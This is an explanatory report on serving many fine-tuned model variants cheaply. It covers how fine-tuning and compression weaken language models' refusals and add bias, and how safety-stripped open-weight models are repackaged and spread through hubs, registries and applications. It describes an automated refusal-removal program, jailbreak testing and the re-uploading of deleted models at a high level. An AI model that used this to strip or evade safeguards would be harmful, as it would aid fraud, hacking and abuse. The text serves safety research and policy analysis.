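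LoRazor's other change does affect the answers. It applies the adapter while reading the prompt and writing the start of the answer, then drops it and lets the base model finish. With both changes, throughput reached 2.56 times vLLM's on the smaller model and 3.02 times on the larger, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points over four tasks. The 128 adapters were copies of four trained ones under different names, so the tests are better evidence about speed than about the range of effects on quality. Users of such a service get text that comes partly from the fine-tune and partly from the base model. A modifier who had tested only the fine-tune would not have tested that mixture.

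Differences in size cause a similar problem. The GPU programs fit their work to the largest adapter in the batch, which slows requests for smaller ones. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* that when rank-8 and rank-128 adapters shared a server, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token rose by 84% for the rank-8 requests. Their system, LoRAServe, puts adapters of similar size on the same servers and moves them as demand changes. It needed up to 50% fewer GPUs than earlier systems to meet the same response times.

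### What users ask for in practice

Jaiswal and colleagues also had a record of real traffic, which most of this research lacks. It covers the week of 22–29 October 2025 at a business they call Company X, which had more than 1,000 adapters in production. For one base model in one region, five adapters received more than 70% of the requests. The others shared 27.6%, and each received well under 1%.

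Demand also varied during the week. One of the five popular adapters followed a daily cycle, and another was steady until a surge near the end. The researchers recommend merging the most popular adapters into their own copies of the base on dedicated servers, and packing the rest together. Company X also needed copies of the base in several regions because of rules about where customer data may go.

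This data covers one company for one week, and the adapters served its own products and customers, so the pattern may differ on a public hosting service. But it resembles the download figures on Hugging Face, where most models have few users. Shared serving helps most with variants that are used too little to justify their own GPU.

### What 100 variants cost

If an 80 GB GPU rents for $2 an hour, it costs $1,440 for a 30-day month. Suppose a company has 100 rarely used variants of an 8-billion-weight model and wants all of them always available.

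| Arrangement | GPUs | Cost per month | Cost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for each variant | 100 | $144,000 | $1,440 |
| Four full copies on each GPU | 25 | $36,000 | $360 |
| Sixteen 4-bit copies on each GPU | 7 | $10,080 | $101 |
| Adapters beside one shared base | 1 | $1,440 | $14.40 |

The hundredfold saving comes from switching from the most wasteful arrangement to the best one. A careful operator without multi-adapter serving would pay 7 to 25 times as much as one with it.

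One GPU can probably handle all the traffic if the variants are rarely used. In the *S-LoRA* tests, one GPU serving 100 adapters of a slightly smaller model handled about 8 requests a second, which is around 690,000 a day, or 6,900 for each variant. A sensible company would rent a second GPU in case the first one fails. That brings the bill to $2,880, still only 2% of the cost of dedicated GPUs, and adding another variant then costs almost nothing.

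Hosting companies sell this directly. Fireworks AI advertises hundreds of adapters at the price of the base model, such as $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, a variant that gets 1,000 requests a day of 500 tokens each would cost $3 a month. The page is undated and its example model is from 2024, so the figure is a better guide to how the company charges than to its current rates. The page's two main ways to deploy an adapter both involve renting GPUs, and the customer pays for one set whether it runs one adapter or hundreds, so someone with a single seldom-used variant would save much less than someone with a hundred.

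Fireworks AI also reports that its customer Cresta, a contact-centre company, deployed thousands of adapters on one cluster at a hundredth of its previous cost. Cresta had been using GPT-4, so some of the saving came from switching to a much smaller open-weight model.

### Training and serving through one interface

Someone modifying a model no longer needs to run any of this machinery. Fireworks AI trains adapters for its customers, also accepts ones trained elsewhere, and says it can add a new one to a running service within seconds. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, announced in 2025, lets customers write their own training procedure while the company runs the hardware. MinT uses a compatible interface. The customer's program gets sample answers from the service, scores them, has the service adjust the adapter, and repeats. It can then export the adapter and send users' requests to it through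 the same service. The base model stays on the operator's machines throughout, and the operator could in principle inspect or block what its customers build.

Sharing the base model lets a newly trained fine-tune be served sooner. Mind Lab compared two ways of deploying a new version of a 4-billion-parameter model. Merging the adapter into the base and loading the resulting 8 GB model took 71.8 seconds, while loading the 252 MB adapter alongside a base that was already running took 0.04 seconds. Training runs can also share a base. Three runs took 29 minutes when they overlapped and 51 minutes when run one after another, with the same peak memory.

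### What does not get cheaper

Sharing doesn't reduce the main calculation. Generating each token still requires computing Wx for every table in the model, plus B(Ax). Fireworks AI says its shared service runs at close to 90% of the base model's speed. A company that generates a billion tokens a month therefore pays about the same for them whether they come from one variant or a hundred. Sharing saves it the cost of GPUs that would otherwise sit idle between requests.

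Popular variants gain little from sharing a base model because their GPUs are rarely idle. If a fine-tune gets enough requests to keep a GPU busy, its operator can merge the adapter into the base model and avoid the extra arithmetic. Sheng and colleagues found that merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU kept stopping to switch between them.

Variants of different base models can't share a copy either. A hundred variants of ten bases need ten copies in memory, and if each variant has a different base, sharing saves no memory. A host that offers adapters for whatever base its customers prefer has to keep each base loaded or make users wait while it loads.

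Serving adapters on a shared base model also excludes full fine-tunes, which many modifiers still prefer. Each full fine-tune has to run as its own copy or as a compressed set of differences from the base model. Compression saves memory but little computation.

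## How fine-tuning and compression change safety and bias

Developers usually test whether a model refuses dangerous requests before they publish it. The results apply only to the published weights, and a derivative with different weights may behave differently. People who modify a model can weaken its safeguards on purpose or by accident. Compression can also weaken them, and a fine-tune can pick up a bias from its training examples.

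### Safeguards removed on purpose

Anyone with a model's weights and modest skills can remove most of its trained refusals at little cost.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 safety-stripped models and five unmodified ones. On average, the safety-stripped models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Some later work cites 74.1% for the stripped models, a figure from an earlier preprint of the same study.

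Sokhansanj drafted the requests with a language model and edited them by hand, avoiding the standard test sets because the people modifying the models may have trained on them. Another AI model classified the answers. In a random sample of 300, its labels for whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time, so the compliance counts look reliable.

Model size made no consistent difference to compliance. Some stripped models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others several times larger. For harmful instructions, such as scripts for fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests for biased content, possibly because modifiers care less about unlocking it. The stripped models still worked, and only about 3% of their replies were errors or nonsense.

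The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is only a rough measure of the effect of stripping. The 20 stripped models were not matched to the five unmodified ones, and several came from families that had no unmodified model in the test. One of the five, itself a fine-tune of another developer's model, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some of the requests were also unsafe only under Chinese content rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, and many people would want a model to answer those.

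Sokhansanj found the stripped models by searching names, tags and descriptions for telltale words. The 80.0% figure therefore describes models whose makers more or less advertise the change, and does not show how many other derivatives have weak safeguards. The test also did not measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone do harm.

### What else changes when refusals go

People who remove refusals from models often present the change as leaving everything else intact. Fafuła (2026) tested this with a task that none of the models ever refused. Each model took the role of a fund's research director and predicted whether a Warsaw-listed share would rise or fall in the coming week, based on a fixed set of analyst briefs and a debate transcript. Fafuła ran the original and modified versions of two model families on 60 shares over 18 weeks, collecting five answers from each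 model per share per week, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

The stripped version predicted a rise more often than the original in both families, by 12.2 percentage points in one and 7.4 in the other. No version had any skill at the task, so the change was in how readily the models predicted a rise rather than in their ability. When prompted for a sentence admitting the prediction's weakness, both stripped versions used fewer words of doubt than the originals. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.11 in one family and fell by less than 0.01 in the other.

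The results confirmed only one of Fafuła's three pre-registered predictions, the rise in optimism. Both stripped models also came from the same modifier, so other ways of removing refusals may have different side effects. Even so, a company that runs a stripped model for a harmless purpose, perhaps because the original refused too many ordinary questions, can't assume that the model's other judgements match the original's.

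Some differences came from compression or prompt formatting rather than from removing refusals. In a pilot, Fafuła compared copies compressed with different quantization programs, and the main finding did not hold up with the uncompressed versions. In a later run, one stripped model came with an outdated prompt-formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it. Most people who download a derivative would not check for either problem.

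### Harmless training can weaken refusals

The imaginary hospital group trained its model on thousands of medical questions with good answers. None of the answers was a refusal, so every training step pushes the model towards answering. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this kind of training can weaken a model's safeguards even when users don't intend it to.

Later studies found that harmless training data can also weaken safety in newer models. In *SaLoRA* (2025), training adapters for four chat models on harmless commonsense questions increased the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer in all four. Before training, that share was zero for two of the models, 1.4% for the third and 47.8% for the fourth. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training two models on school maths problems weakened their refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful examples did.

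*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, although a developer might expect training in a cautious profession to make a model safer. One family of medical fine-tunes was consistently safer, and three others were worse. The likely reason, as with the hospital's data, is that clinical question-answering trains a model to comply with whatever the question asks.

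Researchers at Canada's National Research Council got milder results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They trained adapters for four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each, and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions after every pass through the training data. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then fell. After the fifth pass, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth, which had been fairly unsafe to begin with, had improved.

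They also found a fault in the measurement. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes answered the safety questions with a single letter or word, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Such mistakes could account for part of the drift in other studies, especially where the training answers were short and fixed. They are less likely to explain the maths results, because those training examples contain full worked solutions.

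Even without such mistakes, results are hard to compare. In an earlier paper from the same institution, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) changed apparently trivial details of the training setup and got surprisingly different safety scores. Two careful studies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. It seems safe to say that harmless training often weakens refusals, but finding out how much it does so for a particular fine-tune requires testing that fine-tune.

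Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know they are deploying a model with weaker safeguards. Modifiers who do know can use training methods designed to preserve the safeguards. In *SaLoRA*'s tests, one such method kept the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. These methods only help if the modifier wants to keep the safeguards, as most presumably do.

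### Refusals lost in compression

Compression also changes a model's weights, although it uses no harmful examples and often no examples at all. Liu and colleagues warned that with BitDelta, their one-bit compression method, "crucial alignment information may be lost".

The size of that risk depends on the base model. Original developers usually add refusals during the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. If a server stores the chat model as a delta from the text predictor, the delta contains all the refusal training, and BitDelta keeps only a rough version of it. If the base is already a chat model, its refusals stay in the uncompressed base, and the delta contains only what the modifier added. Liu and colleagues did not measure refusals, but they warned that the danger may grow as BitDelta makes it easier for more people to serve many fine-tunes.

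Tests suggest that ordinary quantization can sharply reduce how often a model refuses requests, even when the quality of its text holds up. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six models, none with more than about 7 billion weights, with the least compressed version of each. In nine of the copies, a standard text-quality score improved or stayed within two points of the original's, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a copy of a model with about 1 billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. A company that tested safety only when the quality score dropped noticeably would have approved all nine.

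All nine results held when a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the answers. The compression method mattered as well as the number of bits. Seven of the nine cases came from the 11 copies Kadadekar made with two widely used 4-bit methods, while none came from six copies in another common 4-bit format.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found that compression can make a model refuse more as well as less. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The original version of one model complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In another test, which made refusing harder, a different model's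 4-bit copy produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, that increase was 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

To find out why quantization changed refusals, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same overall size. These moved individual results up or down, but their average effect was close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding errors up or down, the effect on refusals grew or shrank roughly in proportion, and reversing the direction of every error reversed the effect. The particular pattern of rounding errors therefore caused the shifts, and the number of bits per weight doesn't predict them. Each combination of model and method has its own pattern, which helps explain why earlier studies of quantization contradict one another.

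Trying five dangerous questions on a compressed model reveals very little about its safety. Even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. A small change in the weights can alter one of the first words of a reply, which then affects the rest.

Testing several hundred models is fairly cheap. At the $0.20 per million tokens that Fireworks AI advertises for a small model, 500-token answers to all 1,840 of the Canadian safety questions would cost about 18 cents per model. Judging the answers is harder, as the single-letter replies showed. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand and found that the automated judge had missed many that a person would call harmful.

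The transform that many 4-bit compression methods apply before rounding deserves its own safety tests. When a group of weights shares one scale, a single unusually large weight forces all the others to be rounded coarsely. The transform spreads large values out and, without rounding, would leave the model's computation unchanged. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, surveyed 200 works related to this step and knew of no earlier survey devoted to it. The transform helps determine the rounding errors, and Kaya's results link refusals to those errors, so the choice of transform could well affect safety.

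### Larger losses outside English

Most safety tests are in English, so they can miss larger safety losses in other languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) measured how often models responded safely to the same harmful requests in three languages, before and after compression. The table gives the results for two of the three models under the 4-bit method that caused the largest losses.

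| Model | Version | Safe in English | Safe in Korean | Safe in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| 8 billion weights | 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion weights | original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

The smaller model's 4-bit copy was 7 to 9 points less safe in the other two languages, but an English test would have shown no problem. The larger model was already unsafe in Korean before compression. Its score on a multiple-choice safety quiz also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% in the 4-bit copy, so compression may have damaged that copy more generally. The 8-bit methods usually caused much smaller changes.

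Al Hakim and colleagues also tried a remedy, a program that estimates which weights matter most for safety and fairness, keeps those at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4. In the main test it protected 60% of the weights, for an average of about 11 bits per weight, which gives up most of the memory savings. Protecting 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. That still reduced harmful answers on both English tests they report for that setting, but the model lost 2.7 points on the multiple-choice quiz.

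With 60% protected, the 8-billion-weight model gave safe responses in Korean 66.1% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the original, so the method evidently changes the model's behaviour rather than only preserving it.

### Bias from training data

Bias is harder to see than a refusal because it often appears only when someone compares many answers. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on its past loan decisions, and its staff used to reject applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy people elsewhere. Training treats those decisions as correct and makes the model more likely to repeat them. Each rejection letter the model writes may look reasonable, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone submits applications that are identical except for the address.

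Many bias tests use matched pairs. One common test shows a model pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, where one sentence fits a stereotype and the other does not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a neutral model would score 50. Al Hakim and colleagues ran this test and three others on their compressed models. On this test, the original 8-billion-weight model scored 65.1, and its five compressed copies scored between 64.3 and 66.1.

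The researchers conclude that quantization consistently makes models less fair, but their results are more mixed. On one stereotype test, four of five compressed copies of a model were slightly closer to neutral than the original. On another, all five moved away from neutral, by less than 0.4 of a point each. One of the larger declines was on a test of recognising toxic comments about different groups, where the original model already did no better than guessing. For the models and methods in this study, compression seems to have changed refusals much more than stereotypes.

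A stereotype score is only an indirect sign of how a model will handle a job application or a medical question, so small shifts in it are weak evidence that the model will treat people better or worse in practice. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested only compression, so their results don't show how further training changes bias.

The lender did not intend its bias, but a modifier can also introduce bias deliberately by choosing slanted training examples. As with the hospital and the lender, training raises the probability of whatever answers are in the data, including ones that favour a political party or disparage a minority. Removing refusals is a different operation and may do little to make a model biased in this way. In Sokhansanj's tests, models with their refusals removed complied much less often with requests for biased content than with other kinds of harmful requests.

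There is less evidence on bias than on refusals. None of these studies tried to train a model towards a political or social position, so they give no figures for how much data or money that would take or how far the model would move. They also do not test whether adapters widen gaps in how well a model serves different groups, which matters for cheap serving because adapters are the easiest fine-tunes to run in large numbers.

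Bias testing is harder to standardise than safety testing. The same few hundred dangerous requests can test almost any chat model, but a useful bias test depends on what the model is for. A lender needs matched loan applications, and a hospital needs to check whether its model recommends the same treatment when only the patient's sex or ethnicity changes. A host with a thousand fine-tunes often won't know what its customers use them for, so it can't easily write those tests itself.

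## How modified models are repackaged and spread

A model with its safeguards removed has to pass through a series of uploads, copies and programs to reach people other than its maker, and the people responsible for each step usually don't know one another.

Suppose someone, the producer, removes the refusals from an 8-billion-weight model and uploads the resulting 16 GB file to a model hub. A repackager, using a different account, downloads the file, compresses it to several sizes and uploads the copies in a format made for ordinary computers. One copy then goes into a local registry, an online catalogue that comes with a program for running models on a laptop. Anyone with the program can then install the model with one command. A developer writes a chatbot that sends every question to the installed model, and publishes the code. People who use the chatbot may never learn which model answers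 them or who changed it.

Harmless models are repackaged and spread the same way. For example, the volunteer who compressed the medical fine-tune to fit on a laptop would be repackaging it if they uploaded the copy.

### Producers and repackagers

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, follows this chain in the most detail. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories and used an AI model to sort them into groups, which rejected 30.3% as false matches. The other 12,360, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 sets of harmful training data.

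The AI model labeled the repositories in a single pass, and the researchers did not check its labels against human ones, so the number it misclassified is unknown. The study also leaves out Chinese hubs, private repositories and files shared directly between people, so the real totals could be much higher.

Stripped models have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the copies are spread very unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average just under two.

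At least 1,055 accounts have produced stripped models. Of these, 61% published only one, and the 22 busiest made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is much more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts did some of it, but three made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. The true concentration may be even higher, because the person behind the third account claims to belong to the team that runs the first.

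Only 24% of producers also repackage models, so the two groups are mostly different people, or at least different accounts. 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate. The largest repackager runs a partly automated service and takes requests on a public page with about 3,000 discussions, so it responds to what users want rather than to what producers release. The second-largest chose models whose names or descriptions advertised their lack of safeguards. The third made more than 26,000 conversions, of which models stripped of safeguards were a small part, and its owner may have had no particular interest in them.

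Producers favour models that people can run at home, and those with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the census. The share of new repositories using base models from Chinese developers rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed between 43% and 51% since. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of one Chinese model family rather than to any preference for Chinese models. The producers' choices support that explanation, since the most prolific one took 61% of its base models from Chinese developers while two other leading producers relied mainly on Western ones.

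### When production and use took off

Until late 2025, producers needed some knowledge of a model's internals. Then a developer released a program that automated the job. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producer accounts rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Users of the program were also more likely to publish more than one model. Just under half stopped at one, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

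The program explains much of the rise in production but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for a little over half of the new originals, or about 185 a month. The remaining 150 or so a month is still well above the earlier 89, though some of those may also have come from the program, because 21% of all originals include no information about how they were made.

On GitHub, a site where developers publish code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model or come with one as the default. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated program came out, so the surge in new models can't have started the faster growth.

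10a Labs links the growth to the local registry, which had matured by then and made installation easy. The applications' instructions support the idea that developers take models from the most convenient place, since 43% mention the registry and only 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One model family powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

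The timing is weaker evidence because it shows only that two things happened at once. By 2025, AI tools had made all kinds of small programs quicker to write, and applications built on unmodified models may have multiplied just as fast. Without comparing the two kinds of application, nobody can say how much of the growth the registry caused. If 10a Labs is right, though, the number of applications depends more on how easily developers can install a stripped model than on how many such models exist.

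### What the applications do

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as openly malicious, a category covering hacking, fraud, malware and content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Few of the applications seem to have attracted much attention. On GitHub, where users can star projects they like, they had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

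Human reviewers found a much lower share. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), two security specialists reviewed GitHub projects by hand and found 229 applications built on models without safeguards. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious, all of which offered sexual role-play or storytelling. Such applications also make up about 6% of the 10a Labs collection, so the gap between 6% and 25% probably comes from hacking tools and other categories. These may have grown in the months between the two studies, or the AI classifier may have labelled them malicious more readily than the specialists would have.

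Lin and colleagues also looked at websites that advertise uncensored AI services. They identified the models behind 65 of them, and 52 of those used at least one model without safeguards. Of these 52 sites, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Nearly half used models whose licences forbid commercial use. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users had renamed its models, which hid their origin from customers. Journalists had reported that users could find prompts there describing child sexual abuse, and the service had begun to remove them.

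The evidence from criminal forums is thinner. Lin and colleagues started with 16,106 listings on three forums and identified 32 that concerned models without safeguards. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the paid criminal services. People may also share such advice in private channels that researchers can't see. The paper counts sexual role-play and storytelling among its cybercriminal uses, though much of that is legal in many countries. Its figures are therefore clearer evidence of a large trade in sexual content than of a large trade in hacking.

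Businesses rely on the same producers and repackagers as hobbyists. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model from a well-known producer and offered it through its own paid service. Repackagers made 73 copies of that model, and 77 GitHub applications use either the model or the company's service. Hosted access of this kind was uncommon in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported only one stripped model among the 529 available from a large service that resells access to many models. In September 2026, SC Media, citing TechCrunch, reported that a start-up had begun selling access to stripped models through a web browser or directly to other software. The start-up presents the service as a tool for security testers, who need to reproduce what attackers do, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. Its customers never download a model, so no hub's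 figures will include their use.

### Why the counts differ

Researchers and journalists have published several totals for stripped models, but these totals measure different things. The count by Lin and colleagues is unusual because it does not depend only on what uploaders write. They built a network of models and training datasets, linking each one to any it came from through fine-tuning, merging or compression. They labelled 1,218 models as lacking safeguards and 1,218 as having them, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from each model's description and its relatives. This method can detect a stripped model even when its page reveals nothing, if its parent was also stripped or the refusals had been deleted from its training data.

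This method classified about 99% of the labelled examples correctly, compared with 74% for search terms alone. It flagged 11,598 of 17,104 candidates. But most of the candidates came from a search for telltale words, so the network was more useful for sorting candidates that were already suspected than for finding hidden ones.

Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition than the other studies. They count any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an unmodified base model from its original developer.

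NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one particular technique, up from about 600 in 2024 (carried by WYSU as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) put the number of models carrying any of three common labels at more than 6,500 in July.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Total |
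|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | up to July 2025 | text models without safeguards, including some base models | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | up to September 2025 | text-model repositories that matched 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | stripped originals and compressed copies | 11,635 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | models stripped by one technique | over 6,000 |
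| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models with any of three labels | more than 6,500 |

Copies affect these counts the most. Compressed versions account for 74.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues found and 70% of the 10a Labs figure in the table. The 3,471 originals are a better measure of how many separate stripped models exist, though even some of those may share the same weights.

The counts also differ partly because of their search terms. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes words for role-play, which can match models whose refusals nobody changed. The periods covered differ too, since 10a Labs left out everything uploaded before 2024 and Lin and colleagues go back to 2022. A count taken on one day also misses models that their owners or the hub have already deleted.

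The tenfold rise since 2024 in NPR's own figures is better evidence of growth than the small difference between the May and July counts in the last two rows. Stokel-Walker included more labels than NPR did and covered a longer period, but found almost the same number, which suggests that the two searches worked differently.

In a May 2026 Financial Times story, which the Russian news site The Insider summarised, the developer of the automated program claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads. The 10a Labs census implies only about 800 originals from the same program by early March. People may have made many more in the following two months, but the developer probably also counted compressed copies.

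### What downloads can and can't show

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads for its 8,608 repositories. That sounds like a lot, but one popular unmodified model had 38.4 million at the time. The stripped models came from 1,303 accounts, and the downloads went mostly to a few of them:

| Accounts | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

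The paper's abstract attributes roughly the same 60% to the top 5% of accounts instead of the top five. That must be a mistake, because 5% of 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone have 85.8%.

The paper also reports that compressed copies make up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj concludes that most users want the full-precision files, partly because further modification works better on them. This conflicts with 10a Labs' view that repackaging is the step that makes a stripped model usable.

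The 10.1% figure for compressed copies is probably too low. 10a Labs identified the account with the most downloads, 21.5% of the total, as the largest repackager. If most of its files are compressed copies, they alone account for about a fifth of all downloads. Sokhansanj inferred compression from repository labels, which are often missing or unclear. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from the local registry, where many application developers get their models. Compressed copies could therefore matter a great deal to ordinary users even if full-sized files dominate on the hub.

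Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. One person may download a file once and run it for a year, while a company's automated job may fetch the same file every time it starts a new server. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and it gave no figures for 837 of the repositories in the study. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine and needs no internet connection, so neither Hugging Face nor the original developer sees what anyone asks it.

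The remaining evidence is anecdotal. NPR's story, carried by WYSU, mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives. It also mentions a cybercrime forum user who asked how to get around a model's safeguards for scam calls and was told to try the automated program. Neither case shows that a stripped model led to an attack or fraud.

### Copies after a removal

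When a hub deletes a producer's upload, compressed copies can remain under other accounts, in other formats and in the local registry. 10a Labs argues that deleting the original therefore hardly reduces supply, and that the few large repackagers are the tightest bottleneck in distribution. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not track deleted models to see how many copies survived.

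The main example 10a Labs gives is ambiguous. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest repackager's account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, including 936 stripped copies. 10a Labs maintains that copies of those models remain elsewhere but does not trace them. The deletion also removed 11% of all the copies in the census from Hugging Face, at least for a time.

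The clearest case of models surviving a removal involves image generators. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, a hub for image models banned those that reproduce the likeness of real people. Users had made many of these to create sexual images of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reports that volunteers organised to save the banned models, wrote software to move them in batches, and uploaded them to Hugging Face under names that gave no hint of their purpose. People could find them through a separate website.

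By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on another site. University of Zurich researchers estimate that the first hub deleted at least 50,000, so at most about a tenth were known to have reappeared on this site within about two months. Others may have gone elsewhere or escaped notice. The first hub had announced its ban in advance, which gave people time to save the files. An unannounced deletion might leave fewer copies.

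Text models also spread to other hubs before anyone tries to remove them. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs for the 11,598 models they had found on Hugging Face, and 3,826 (33%) were on at least one. According to the pages on those hubs, the files came straight from Hugging Face. This overlap is better evidence of spread than the ratio of copies to originals, because these models would still be available if Hugging Face deleted its versions. It doesn't show how long the other hubs would keep them.

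Sometimes people can download a near-equivalent of a deleted model, even if no copy of the original survives. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped model whose page advertised it for cyberattacks, Stokel-Walker reports. In November the same account still offered another stripped version of the same base model, though users had to accept conditions to download it. A determined criminal could also strip a model alone, but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still very different from handing finished models to everyone.

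## Does cheaper storage and serving lead to more misuse?

If giving everyone finished models makes misuse more likely, as Woodward suggests, it is because effort and expense deter some people. Cheaper fine-tuning, storage and serving reduce the expense further. Chan and colleagues argue in detail that this should increase the danger, though extending their argument to the cost of running a fine-tune requires a further inference.

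### From cheaper fine-tuning to more misuse

Chan and colleagues treat risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure (how much contact people have with them) and vulnerability (how badly that contact hurts them). Their argument is only about hazard, so even if they are right, risk could stay level if people became less exposed or less vulnerable.

Chan and colleagues give the example of small non-state groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. Each group compares what it would gain with what the attack would cost, and goes ahead if the gain is greater. The gain depends on the group's motives, which the price of fine-tuning doesn't affect. The cost does depend on that price, because a model trained to coach the group could make up for some of the expertise it lacks. Cheaper fine-tuning therefore lowers the cost of an attack, and some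 groups for which it was not quite worthwhile will go ahead. Chan and colleagues do not claim that every such group will attack, only that on balance more will.

That argument is complete for groups short of money, but others are short of expertise and would need training code and suitable data. Tutorials and free software have mostly met the need for code. Whether these groups can get the data is harder to judge. Removing safeguards takes no rare data, but adding a dangerous ability that the original developer left out might take data the group can't get, and some of the necessary knowledge may never have been written down. Chan and colleagues also cite an opposing view that testing a biological agent is far harder than making it and is the main obstacle to an attack.

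One objection is that if the cost of training a model from scratch keeps falling, attackers will eventually not need anyone's published weights. Chan and colleagues reply that if a leading model cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Society could use those years to prepare, for instance by developing drugs that work against many viruses.

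In 2023 they thought the argument applied mainly to the next generation of models, since the existing ones did not seem to help with chemical attacks. That reservation has weakened. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three leading developers that added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. It also estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so they may well have reached the same level by now.

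### Defenders and testers

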